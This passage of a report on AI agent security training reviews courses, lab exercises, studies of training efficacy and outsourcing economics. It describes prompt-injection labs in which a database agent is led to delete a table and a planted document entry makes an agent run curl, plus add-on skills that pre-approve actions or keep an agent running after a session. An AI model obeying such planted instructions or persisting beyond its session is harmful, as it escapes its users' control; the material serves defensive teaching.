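Price is a poor guide to how much practice a learner gets. GitHub's free game consists entirely of practice, and lectures take up less than three of the six hours in OWASP's $99 course on writing add-on skills. Prices for short courses also vary widely. In 2026, Antisyphon Training charged $25 for a live four-hour workshop on testing AI applications, while the two-day *AI Agent Security Masterclass* at the hacker conference DEF CON cost $3,000.

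### A lab from set-up to debrief

One of Feng and Baker-Robinson's exercises gives students an agent that answers plain-English questions about a database. The agent uses a ready-made toolkit that can run any database command. Students first ask for one user's password hash, the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, and the agent looks it up. Next they ask it to delete the table of users. Finally, they ask for the hash again but add a deletion command after the user's name, as in SQL injection. Either of the last two requests can destroy the data.

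The learner has to notice that a plain request was enough to delete the table, because the agent had a power its task never required. A filter for suspicious text would not remove that power. The fix replaces the toolkit with a single tool that runs one fixed lookup, and ordinary code first rejects any username containing anything other than letters and digits. Both attacks then fail, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

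The repaired code still has flaws that a learner who stops when the two attacks fail will miss, and the instructor can cover them in the debrief. The tool doesn't check who is asking, so anyone who can talk to the agent can still fetch any user's password hash. It also pastes the username into the text of the database command, which leaves the check on letters and digits as the only barrier to SQL injection. A parameterised query would add a second barrier. The check also rejects usernames such as O'Brien, so a developer may soon be tempted to loosen it.

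In the later document exercise, the attacker hides a command in a document instead of talking to the agent. The agent has one tool that searches a set of documents and another that runs commands on a Linux machine. A document about the Pokémon Bulbasaur lists its abilities, and one entry imitates the format in which the agent requests a command. When a user asks about Bulbasaur's abilities, the agent reads the entry and runs the command, which downloads a web page. It then reports that the abilities are Growl, Tackle and Curl. Curl is the name of the program that downloaded the page.

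The user did nothing wrong and received an answer that looks nearly right, so students have to read the record of the agent's actions to see what happened. Feng and Baker-Robinson trace the attack to the lack of code to clean the search results and to a command tool that accepts whatever the agent sends it. Removing the command tool is a better repair than filtering out the planted sentence, as some students will want to do. An attacker can reword the sentence, and the agent doesn't need to run commands to answer questions about Pokémon. If its other jobs do require commands, students can give it a narrow tool for each one and block unnecessary outgoing connections. They can then test the repair by assuming that the model follows the instructions in the document and checking that nothing harmful runs.

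### What the syllabi cover and what they miss

Most of the technical courses cover prompt injection, excessive permissions and untrustworthy add-ons, three of the main problems that testers have found in deployed agents. Threat modelling is also common, but the time spent on it varies widely. INNOQ includes it in a two-day course, while OWASP spends half an hour on it in its course for authors and three hours in its course for architects.

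A programme's title can overstate how much security it teaches. Only three of the ten short courses in Coursera's *Agentic AI Development & Security Specialization* are mainly about security, and they take up six of its 26 hours. These three cover software dependencies, access to services and threat modelling, but none of the ten course descriptions mentions prompt injection. OWASP's programme for add-on skills doesn't mention it either, though it does cover command injection and excessive access. A developer could learn useful things from either programme and still not expect that an e-mail could redirect an agent.

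Far fewer syllabi mention control of outgoing connections, although both of IBM's penetration tests found this control lacking. Of the programmes in the table, only SEC546 lists a lab on limiting such connections. Other instructors may well cover the subject under sandboxing, but a learner can build a sandbox that looks secure without restricting its network access.

Training programmes give less attention to testing than to attacks. OWASP asks authors to write security tests and NobleProg includes automated attacks, but learners in many other labs try an exploit once and move on. They should repeat each attack and count the successes, and write tests that fail when a colleague removes a protection. Few open-source projects test for prompt injection, so this kind of testing is probably the most useful exercise an organisation could add to a course it buys.

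Courses on scanning may teach the unhelpful habit of treating every warning as a real risk. In OWASP's training, learners configure an automatic check that can stop a release when a scanner finds a problem, but most warnings about outdated packages in ClawHub's add-on skills concerned code that an attacker couldn't reach. An exercise could give learners ten warnings, only one of them about a flaw that an attacker can reach, and ask them to trace the path from an e-mail to that flaw.

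None of the programmes in the table lists an exercise in designing approval requests that a busy person can judge. NobleProg teaches learners to add approval steps, but an extra step will give little protection to users who approve almost everything. A team could cover this in an hour by showing colleagues twenty requests from its own agent, one of them harmful, and counting how many people spot the harmful one.

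### Building a programme by role

An organisation can combine these courses according to what people do. Everyone who builds agents needs basic training, including marketing or finance employees who connect an assistant to a mailbox without writing code. GitHub's game suits this group because it takes two hours and requires no experience. It doesn't cover which tools the employer permits, how to restrict who can message an agent, or whom to ask before connecting one to customer data, so the organisation has to add its own session on these. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*, reports that awareness training works better when it links risks to the business than when it is generic.

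Developers who mainly write agents need longer labs in which they repair code. INNOQ's course is about the right length, and a company can ask for a private session. The company could also adapt the free Portland State exercises to its own product. For the online shop with the refund agent, the database lab could become a payments lab. Learners would start with a tool that can refund any amount to anyone, replace it with a more restricted one, and show that payments stop at $1,000 a day. Someone who knows the product would have to write and maintain the exercise, but developers would be repairing a system they recognise.

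Security champions need practice in reviewing other people's designs. A specialist can take a champion through several real reviews, first explaining each decision and later letting the champion lead while the specialist checks the result. This mentoring takes time from specialists, who are scarce, so a company with one specialist can probably support only a few champions at once. The champions also need time away from their normal work, or they will do little security work.

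Published examples of mentoring for agent security are rare. OWASP requires candidates for its architect certificate to mentor at least two junior developers. According to WeAreDevelopers, a GitHub fund gives open-source projects $10,000 a year along with three weeks of security training and mentoring from experts. This support goes to maintainers, who can change their project's code themselves, whereas a champion inside a company often has to persuade a manager first.

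Testers need specialist training because they have to find new attacks and explain them to developers. SANS Institute's SEC536 teaches penetration testing of AI systems, and Antisyphon's workshop gives a much cheaper introduction. SEC546 is better suited to staff who monitor agents and respond to incidents, because its labs cover stopping a rogue agent and protecting its memory. Managers who approve agents may benefit from ISACA's certificate, but it would be a poor substitute for a developer's lab.

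Training costs differ between these groups. Suppose 100 employees build agents, 20 write agents as their main work, and two are testers. The game is free and takes 200 hours of working time. A two-day course for the 20 developers takes 320 hours and, at DEF CON's price of $3,000 each, costs $60,000. Sending both testers on a SANS course at $8,780 each adds $17,560. The company could save most by teaching its developers in-house, if it has somebody who can teach them.

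### How the NICE framework describes the work

Employers can use a workforce framework to decide who needs which training. The best-known American one is NIST's NICE framework, a public catalogue of cybersecurity work. According to Prebil (2024), a NIST workforce analyst, it combines task statements, which describe the work, with knowledge and skill statements, which describe the person doing it. A work role groups the tasks, knowledge and skills for one kind of work. A competency area groups knowledge and skills in one subject, such as cryptography, that people in several roles may need.

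In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added the first statements to the framework's AI security competency area, 70 on knowledge and 20 on skills. NIST wrote 38 new statements and took the other 52 from its existing catalogue, which fits the view that securing AI draws heavily on ordinary security expertise. The smaller number of skill statements is less encouraging, because a developer can know what least privilege means and still give an agent the wrong permissions.

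NIST also changed the area's description. The earlier version, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA still presents, covers securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and reducing the threat from malicious use. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to gain their benefits while limiting the risks. An informed office worker could meet much of the new description, so an employer who needs an engineer to isolate an agent's code should ask for more than competence in "AI security".

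NIST describes the competency area as broad and basic in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, and expects to add more specific AI statements to work roles. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, added a role for managing supply chain risks and filled in a competency area on sharing security work between developers and operations staff. It did not add a role for AI or agent security, or the role for training managers that had appeared in NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Component Updates For Public Comment*. SANS links SEC545 to six existing roles, ranging from secure systems development to network operations.

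For now, employers have to write the detailed tasks and skills themselves. The online shop could start with the secure systems development role, add the AI security area, and then write a task such as "enforce the daily refund limit outside the model". The matching skill would be to show that the limit holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. NIST's edits are a good guide to how specific these statements should be. It deleted "skill in implementing countermeasures" from the catalogue as too broad. Many course objectives, such as "understand prompt injection", are also too broad because they don't specify what a developer should be able to do.

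### How quickly courses date, and who sells them

SANS has had to rewrite SEC545 repeatedly. *Why SEC545* (AbuGharbia, 2024) introduced the course in November 2024. The *SEC545 Brochure* (SANS Institute) describes a one-day version, which SANS later expanded to three days and then five. The course description in the *Q2 2025 Product Catalog* (SANS Institute, 2025) mentions agents but not MCP, which Anthropic had released the previous November. MCP appears in the *Q1 2026 Product Catalog* (SANS Institute, 2026). The lessons may have changed before the catalogue did, but someone who took the one-day course would now be missing most of the syllabus.

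Certificates change more slowly. CompTIA expects to retire the current SecAI+ exam about three years after launch, and AAISM holders must renew every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, a US government careers listing. Asked whether it will update the AAISM exam, ISACA says its exams concentrate on "core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future". That is reasonable for managers, who will still have to decide who is responsible for an agent when protocols change. For developers, a certificate from early 2026 is weak evidence that they can configure the tools they use at the end of the year.

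Old labs can remain useful if the instructor separates the principle from the product. The Bulbasaur attack imitates a text format for tool requests. Many newer agents send these requests as separate structured messages, so the same document might now fail. But the search results still reach the model as text, and an unrestricted command tool is still dangerous. *From Texts to Shields* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes rapid change among six lessons from a pilot course that closely resembles the Portland State one, and advises engineers to expect to adapt. An organisation that teaches its own labs should rerun the attacks whenever it changes its model or framework. If an attack stops working, the instructor needs to find out why before telling learners that the problem has gone away.

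Many providers also sell security products. Proofpoint, a security vendor, certifies people as AI agent security specialists after three one-hour sessions, each with a short exam that requires a perfect score. Cyera, a data-security vendor, has a better teaching idea in its *Certified Agentic Security Practitioner*. The modules follow one proposed agent, which would prepare briefings about customers, and learners decide whether and how to launch it. Neither vendor has much reason to explain when a customer could solve a problem by removing one of an agent's tools instead of buying a product.

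Microsoft's *Security for Software Development Company Series Season 2* mixes general teaching with product demonstrations. Four of the nine sessions on its 2026 agenda mention specific Microsoft products in their descriptions. This may suit companies that already use those products, since developers have to learn real settings. Other companies should check whether their staff could apply each lesson with other vendors' tools.

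Training companies have a different incentive because they earn money from exams, renewals and further courses. SANS and its affiliated certification body, GIAC, announced plans for four AI-focused certificates by the end of 2026. SANS tells prospective students that employers are still defining many of the jobs its agent course prepares them for. Until those jobs are better defined, an employer can learn more about a candidate by giving them a small vulnerable agent and an hour to repair it than by looking for a particular certificate.

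## Experiments and classroom studies on whether training works

A course can cover the right subjects without making the agents its learners build any less vulnerable. To test whether it works, researchers would have to attack agents built by developers who took the course and by similar developers who did not, then compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The available evidence comes from one small classroom study of add-on skills and from larger experiments on related subjects, including web programming, coding assistants and phishing.

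### A classroom exercise on add-on skills

In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe an exercise they taught at the University of Washington Tacoma in spring 2026. The 22 students (12 senior undergraduates and 10 graduate students) were taking security courses and could already read code. They had to decide whether to install three add-on skills from an imaginary marketplace.

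Each add-on skill did something useful and contained a harmless script. The risk was in its instructions and settings, so a student who read only the script would have found nothing wrong. One skill saved assignment reminders in its own instruction file, so the agent would treat them as instructions in later sessions. Another told the agent to treat follow-up actions as already approved during routine maintenance. The third kept the agent running after the user's session ended.

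Students first wrote down whether they would approve each add-on skill, require changes or reject it. They then ran a scanner, which flagged one problem in each skill, and revised their recommendations. Being able to require changes encouraged them to look for repairs, such as saving reminders in a separate file.

Eleven students answered surveys before and after the exercise. Their average confidence that they could apply the audit workflow rose from 2.7 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and the number who agreed they could rose from 3 to 11. Three other confidence ratings rose by 1.0 to 1.3 points. In written answers before the exercise, only one student mentioned reading an add-on skill's instructions. Afterwards, six explained that an auditor has to check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs.

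Wen and colleagues treat the ratings as self-reported confidence, not measured learning. An instructor had just led the students through the workflow, so they would probably have felt more confident even if they had learned little. Half the class did not respond, and the study had no comparison group. Students wrote their recommendations on worksheets before and after the scan. The researchers could have used these to count how many students spotted each risk unaided, but they did not collect the worksheets as data.

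Even the worksheets would not have shown whether students could tell safe add-on skills from dangerous ones. All three skills were risky, so a student who objected to everything would have done as well as one who could tell the difference. A better test would include some safe skills and some with dangerous scripts, all new to the students.

The exercise is more useful for showing what a course needs to correct. In class, students who found nothing wrong with a script tended to conclude that the whole add-on skill was safe. Yet respondents went into the exercise most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill.

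### Studies based on learners' opinions

Workplace training often gets the same kind of evaluation. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) asked industrial developers who had played a security game whether they had learned new techniques and felt prepared to handle secure coding at work. An organiser can learn from such answers whether people valued the event, but not whether their next program was safer.

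In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) used GPT-4o mini to insert security flaws into students' own projects, and an instructor chose the most plausible result for each student. They randomly assigned 71 students to see either their own altered code or, for comparison, a textbook example of the same kind of flaw. The students then answered twelve survey questions on topics such as their understanding, confidence and interest.

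Only one of the twelve questions showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion (1.93 against 2.37 on a five-point scale). With twelve questions, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46% if the answers were independent. The paper's text describes the personalised group's learning ratings as consistently higher, but its table shows higher ratings for the textbook group on understanding (4.40 against 4.27) and confidence (4.33 against 4.15). The reported effect size for confusion, 2.53, must be an error because that measure can't exceed 1.

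The students were not asked to find or repair a flaw. Many said in their comments that they found the examples more relevant, so a company that builds labs around its own agent can expect some learners to feel the same. But the study provides no evidence that those learners will learn more.

Charles Weir, a British researcher, and his colleagues have worked with professional teams. In *Promoting Developer Security*, Weir, Blair and colleagues proposed six hours of facilitated workshops, spread over three months, for teams that lack security experts or don't give security much attention. The workshops aim to motivate teams and make them aware of ways to make software safer. Weir, Becker and colleagues ran workshops in three software organisations and interviewed participants before, immediately after and twelve months later. They found that the workshops could help teams with little or no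 security experience, and that the improvement lasted.

The study lasted a year, much longer than most studies of developer training, and involved real teams with products to deliver. But it had no comparison teams, so other changes during the year could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also ran the workshops themselves, so participants may have been generous when asked whether the lessons helped. The approach should work fairly well for securing agents, since it teaches a team to discuss its own risks. Someone would still have to explain prompt injection, which a team new to agents may not think of.

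### Experience, training and the security of code

The code developers write is a better measure than opinion. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. All were told to pay attention to security while writing part of a web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links.

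Two researchers checked each program for five weaknesses and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. The weaknesses were SQL injection, insecure password storage, poor input checking, cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (a logged-in user's browser sends a request the user did not intend).

The 138 people whose programs worked scored low, averaging 1.8 out of 5 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. Yet participants rated the security of their solutions at 5.2 to 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale. This gap is a good reason to be wary of studies that measure only confidence.

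Developers with more general programming experience wrote safer code. Jost and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of avoiding a weakness change with each extra standard deviation of experience (about five years). Their text gives a ratio of 1.43, but their table gives 1.23, and the text mentions a 23% increase a few lines later. The figures in the table are consistent with one another, so 1.23 is the safer choice. Starting from the overall average of 41% of weaknesses avoided, a ratio of 1.23 implies a rise to about 46%, or a quarter of a point on the five-point score, while 1.43 implies a rise to about 50%. Both effects are modest, and senior developers may differ from junior ones in ways other than experience.

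Self-reported security experience did not predict safer code. People who reported some averaged 1.95 points and people who reported none averaged 2.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. "Security experience" could mean a short course, a degree, a job at a security company or a hobby, so this comparison does not measure the effect of training. It is still another reason to test job candidates instead of relying on the courses they list.

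The paid version of Gemini seemed to help, with an odds ratio of 1.54 compared with no AI (p = 0.025), but the result was not statistically significant after a correction for comparing three groups (p = 0.065). The experiment also used old models (Google launched the paid version, Gemini Advanced, in 2024), so it can't show how much current assistants help.

About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two Gemini groups. At least 93% of programs in every group were vulnerable to request forgery, and only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent it. People rarely ask an assistant about an attack they don't know exists. Likewise, a developer who doesn't know that an e-mail can redirect an agent probably won't ask for protection against it, however good the assistant is.

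*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) tested whether help with security has a lasting benefit for 56 junior developers. Some used a new tool that highlighted the code responsible for a flaw, while others used existing tools that mainly identified the flaw's type or location. When they later had to secure code without any tool, those who had been shown the responsible code had improved more. How much more is unclear, because the abstract gives 17.0% and the introduction 9%. The study dealt with ordinary source code, but it gives some support to exercises in which learners trace an attacker's text through an agent.

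### Incentives compared with knowledge

Developers may know about a risk but not deal with it because they have more pressing work. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward would help. At the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, 84 software engineering students with no formal security education formed 14 teams and spent a term writing multiplayer Android games. Every team received the same security scan reports. Eight teams could earn bonus marks for reducing the security warnings, and six for improving general code quality. The bonus could raise a student's final mark by a full grade.

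The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 warnings per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others (p = 0.034). When the researchers accounted for project stage and whether the code ran on the phone or the server, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.28).

The groups may also have differed from the start. At the first assessment, before any bonus was available, server code from the security-bonus teams had about 18 warnings on average, compared with 56 for the other teams. The bonus rewarded later improvement, so it gave teams no reason to start with clean code. The researchers assigned whole course sections to each condition, mostly with different instructors, so differences in teaching could explain part of the gap.

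Rass and colleagues also cite the ratio of each team's later warning density to its earlier one. For server code, it averaged 4.9 among the security-bonus teams and 2.7 among the other teams. They interpret the higher ratio as greater improvement, but by the formula they give for the bonus, it means the code got worse. The difference between the groups was not significant.

The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that rewards work. It also can't show whether a company should spend on bonuses or courses, because none of the teams received security training. For agents, a reward based on warnings could do harm, because developers could earn it by updating packages that no attacker can reach while leaving a dangerous script alone. A company that wants to try incentives would do better to reward teams whose agents withstand a penetration test.

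### Learning with a coding assistant

Developers often use an AI assistant while learning a new framework. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how this affects what they learn. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

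The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

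Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger programmers.

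Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, similarly found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was no longer available. Their assisted results had overstated what they could do alone. An instructor who judges learners by labs completed with an AI assistant could overestimate their ability in the same way.

Neither experiment involved security, and Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of the task. The AI assistant in their study was also much less capable than current coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't have to work out what to ask, but did not test this.

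In a security lab, an AI assistant could repair a vulnerable agent before the learner understands why the attack worked. A sensible precaution is to have learners trace the attack themselves and use the assistant only for explanations until they have proposed a repair. Developers will have assistants at work, so testing them without one may underestimate what they can produce, but it is still useful for checking whether they could notice that an assistant has given an agent too much access.

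### Field trials of phishing training

The largest trial of workplace security training tested whether employees could avoid phishing, e-mails that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical organisation. Each employee received one fake phishing message a month for eight months in 2023. If they clicked the link, employees in four randomly chosen groups saw training material, while those in a fifth group saw only an error page.

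On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, which would mean about 170 fewer clicks on a message sent to 10,000 people. The choice of message mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a message about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

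Employees also had to take a separate security course every year. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because the hospital had no control group that went without the course.

Low engagement probably explains part of the disappointing result. More than half of the training sessions that followed a failed test lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of failing later tests than people who were offered one but did not finish it. Interactive training may work, or more careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues see some evidence for the training itself, because completing an ordinary page of advice brought no such benefit.

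Earlier field research was no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months. In the group offered training, 801 people fell for at least two fake messages, compared with 647 in the group without it. Some may have misread the training page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack. In a later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training did reduce failures slightly. But Ho and colleagues note that e-mails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well, so the reminder may account for much of the benefit.

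These results apply most directly to people who approve an agent's actions, since they also have to spot a rare harmful request among many harmless ones. If training barely reduces clicks on phishing links, a company should not rely on it to make approvers careful.

Unlike the hospital staff in the phishing trials, developers can take time to choose an agent's tools and permissions and can ask a colleague to review the decision. One good decision, such as enforcing a refund limit outside the model, continues to protect the company when nobody is paying attention. Training could therefore help developers more than it helped the hospital staff, but the phishing trials can't show whether it does.

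### What researchers measured, and for how long

The studies closest to agent security have the weakest measurements, while the best-designed experiments concern other skills.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 11 students | Confidence and written answers | Before and after an exercise | None |
| Frazier and Damevski | 71 students | Opinions | After one example | Textbook example |
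| Weir and colleagues | Teams in 3 organisations | Interviews | 12 months | None |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Weaknesses in code | One task | No AI, free AI and paid AI |
| Islam and colleagues | 56 junior developers | Code secured without help | After using a tool | Other tools |
| Rass and colleagues | 84 students in 14 teams | Scanner warnings | One term | Bonus for general quality |
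| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz on a new library | One session | No AI |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 employees | Clicks on fake phishing | 8 months | No training after a click |

None of these studies measured real security incidents. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which found fewer incidents at those that spent more time on security training. Incidents are closer to what an employer cares about, but organisations that train more may also have bigger security budgets and better technical protection, which could explain the difference.

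Most of the studies also end too early to show whether people remember what they learned. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier research found that scores on security quizzes rose after awareness training but returned to their original level within four or five months. One study found that the gain disappeared after a month. Developers who use a skill every week may retain it longer, but the framework they learned it on may change in the meantime.

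Nobody has properly tested agent security training, so the lack of good evidence doesn't mean that it fails. But a provider has no basis for promising that a course will reduce successful attacks by a particular amount. A buyer who hears such a claim should ask what the provider measured and what happened to a similar group that did not take the course.

### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would randomly assign teams of developers to a security course or to other training of equal length, such as a course on building agents that leaves out security. Every team would then build the same agent. A refund agent for an online shop would be a good choice because it reads messages from strangers and handles money, so researchers could measure the damage from attacks in dollars.

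Adding two more groups to the experiment would show whether secure components can replace training. One group would get a hardened sandbox and ready-made payment limits but no course, and the other would get the components and the course. If untrained teams with good components did as well as trained teams, companies could focus on buying or building better components. If the untrained teams switched the protections off or set the limits too high, the case for training would be stronger.

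*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes precautions for experiments that compare human and AI-written code. Participants should receive identical instructions, researchers should run all the code in the same environment, and each program should pass a functional test before anyone assesses its security. The functional test matters for the refund agent because an agent that never issued refunds would be safe from refund fraud but wouldn't do its job.

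Dropping programs that don't work can also distort the results. In the Gemini experiment, 12 of the 53 people using the free version submitted programs that didn't work, compared with 3 of the 53 using the paid version. If the analysis drops the weakest developers from one group but not the other, the first group will look better than it should. The researchers should therefore publish results for all teams as well as for those with working agents.

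They should also let every team use the same coding assistant and record how each team uses it. A ban would be unrealistic and hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway.

Penetration testers would then attack the agents without knowing which teams had taken the course. All agents should face the same set of attacks, because a difference in difficulty could easily hide the effect of training, as the phishing messages showed. The testers should have a fixed amount of time to adapt their attacks to each agent. They would record how often each attack succeeded, how much money it cost and whether the logs showed what had happened. A separate test, in which the model always obeys the attacker, would show whether the other protections still work.

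The number of teams an experiment needs depends on how much training helps. If testers can break into 80% of the agents built by untrained teams and 40% of those built by trained teams, an experiment with about 23 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the same chance would require about 97 teams in each group. Six months later, the teams should build a different agent with a different framework, to show whether they learned principles or only the settings of one product.

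A company that already plans to train several hundred developers could get some of this evidence at little extra cost. It probably can't train everyone at once, so it could randomly choose which teams go first. Its penetration testers could then attack agents built by trained and untrained teams before the others take the course.

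## Economic theory on building expertise in-house or buying it

An effective training course is worth paying for only if the company wants its own people to secure its agents. Since the 1930s, economists have studied which work firms should keep in-house, first for industry in general and later for managed security services, in which an outside provider runs or monitors a client's defences. Much of their reasoning also applies to securing AI agents, although they did not write about agents.

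### Transaction costs

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. Long-term service contracts are especially awkward because the buyer doesn't yet know exactly what the supplier will need to do. An employment contract avoids this problem by setting broad limits and letting the employer decide the details later.

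Suppose the online shop pays a consultant to secure its refund agent, and the contract covers the agent's four tools. If the shop adds a fifth tool, it has to renegotiate with the consultant, but it can ask an employee to look at the new tool without a new contract. Coase expected a firm to take on work until organising one more task in-house cost as much as buying it. Managers do worse as they oversee more activities, so no firm does everything itself.

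*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes how he turned this idea into testable predictions. The most important factor is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses its value outside one business relationship. For example, a consultant who spends a month learning the shop's payment system can't sell that knowledge to anyone else. When work needs only general knowledge, Williamson expects companies to buy it, since a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. When it needs a lot of specific knowledge and conditions are likely to change in ways no contract covers, he expects companies to do it themselves. If they hired a supplier instead, the two would depend on each other, and either could take advantage of the other when something unforeseen happened.

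Specific knowledge can also build up during a contract. Ten testing firms may bid for the shop's first assessment, but after two years the winner can raise its price because it knows the system and its rivals would have to learn it. Williamson notes that buyers can sometimes redesign a product to make it less specific, though it then performs somewhat worse. An agent built on a popular framework with a standard sandbox should be easier for a new tester to assess than one with custom controls, even if the custom controls fit the task better.

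How often a company needs the work also matters, but frequent need can favour either building in-house or buying. *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) explains that a specialised in-house arrangement is easier to pay for when a company uses it often. But a supplier that expects repeat business has a reason to deal fairly, which makes buying safer.

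Researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times by 2006, and Williamson describes the results as broadly supportive. None of those tests could have involved agents built on language models. Williamson also warns that people can use vaguely defined transaction costs to explain any arrangement after the fact, so it is best to write down the theory's predictions before looking at what companies do.

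### Predictions for each security task

| Task | Knowledge of the company needed | Frequency | Ease of specifying in a contract | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | High | Every new agent or tool | Moderate | Keep inside, with outside review |
| Permission design | Very high | Every change | Low | Keep inside |
| Periodic testing | Moderate | A few times a year | High for scope, low for effort | Buy |
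| Monitoring | Low for common attacks, high for odd behaviour | Constant | High for response times | Split |
| Incident response | Low for forensics, high for decisions | Rare | Low | Split |

Permission design is the clearest case for using internal staff, because only the shop knows its customers well enough to set the refund agent's daily limit. Outside experts may know more attacks to include in a threat model, but internal staff know which data would hurt the company most if it leaked.

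Whether to monitor in-house or outsource is harder to decide. In *The Case for Outsourcing Security*, an essay from the early 2000s, Bruce Schneier estimates that watching a network around the clock takes five full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, so each would work 1,752, with no allowance for supervisors or backup. Most of that time would be dull, and good analysts would leave. A provider can share its analysts among many clients and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the others. Schneier had founded a company that sold monitoring, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect the staffing arithmetic.

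An outside analyst will still struggle with some attacks on agents. If the refund agent makes forty payments in an hour, someone has to know whether the shop has just recalled a faulty lamp, which could explain the refunds. The shop could pay a provider to monitor the agent at night and keep an employee on call who can answer that question and switch the agent off.

Schneier advises companies to buy expert help, such as scanning, monitoring and forensics, but to keep management in-house. He cites Salinas Network Services, which he calls the largest firewall management company of its day. It went bankrupt because its customers expected the individual attention they would get from employees but would not pay enough for it. A bankruptcy can have many causes, but Williamson would expect such individualized work to be difficult to sell.

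### When neither side can see the other's effort

A contract for periodic testing can name the agent, the dates and the report, but it can't easily specify how hard the tester will look. A short list of findings may mean that the agent is secure or that the tester stopped early. Ding and Yurcik (2005), in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, point out that a provider can increase its profit by working less hard than it promised, a problem economists call moral hazard.

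Clients can also fail to do their part. HKUST (2021), a Hong Kong university, gives the example of the American retailer Target, which didn't act when its provider, FireEye, warned it of an attack. The breach exposed the data of more than 100 million customers and cost Target $148 million. Testers face the same problem when a client fixes none of the flaws they report.

The obvious remedy is to make the provider pay for breaches. Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, show why this isn't enough. In a slightly simplified version of their model, the client puts in effort x and the provider effort y, at costs C(x) and D(y). A breach costs the client L and happens with probability P, which falls as either side tries harder. The client pays a fee F, and the provider refunds a share b of any loss. Then:

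Client's expected cost = F + (1 − b) × P × L + C(x)

Provider's expected profit = F − b × P × L − D(y)

Each side adds effort until a little more would cost it as much as it saves:

Client: (1 − b) × L × (−∂P/∂x) = C′(x)

Provider: b × L × (−∂P/∂y) = D′(y)

The fee appears in neither condition, so a higher fee alone does not increase the provider's effort. The best joint result requires each side to take the whole loss L into account. The client does so only if b = 0 and the provider only if b = 1, so no single refund rate achieves that result.

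To illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers, suppose a breach costs $1 million and its probability is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5x − 0.5y), where x and y are the two sides' levels of effort. Each side pays $125,000 times the square of its effort.

| Contract | Client's effort | Provider's effort | Chance of a breach | Expected loss plus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, no refund | 0.8 | 0 | 24% | $320,000 |
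| Full refund | 0 | 0.8 | 24% | $320,000 |
| Refund of half the loss | 0.4 | 0.4 | 24% | $280,000 |
| Full refund if the client's effort reaches 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% | $240,000 |

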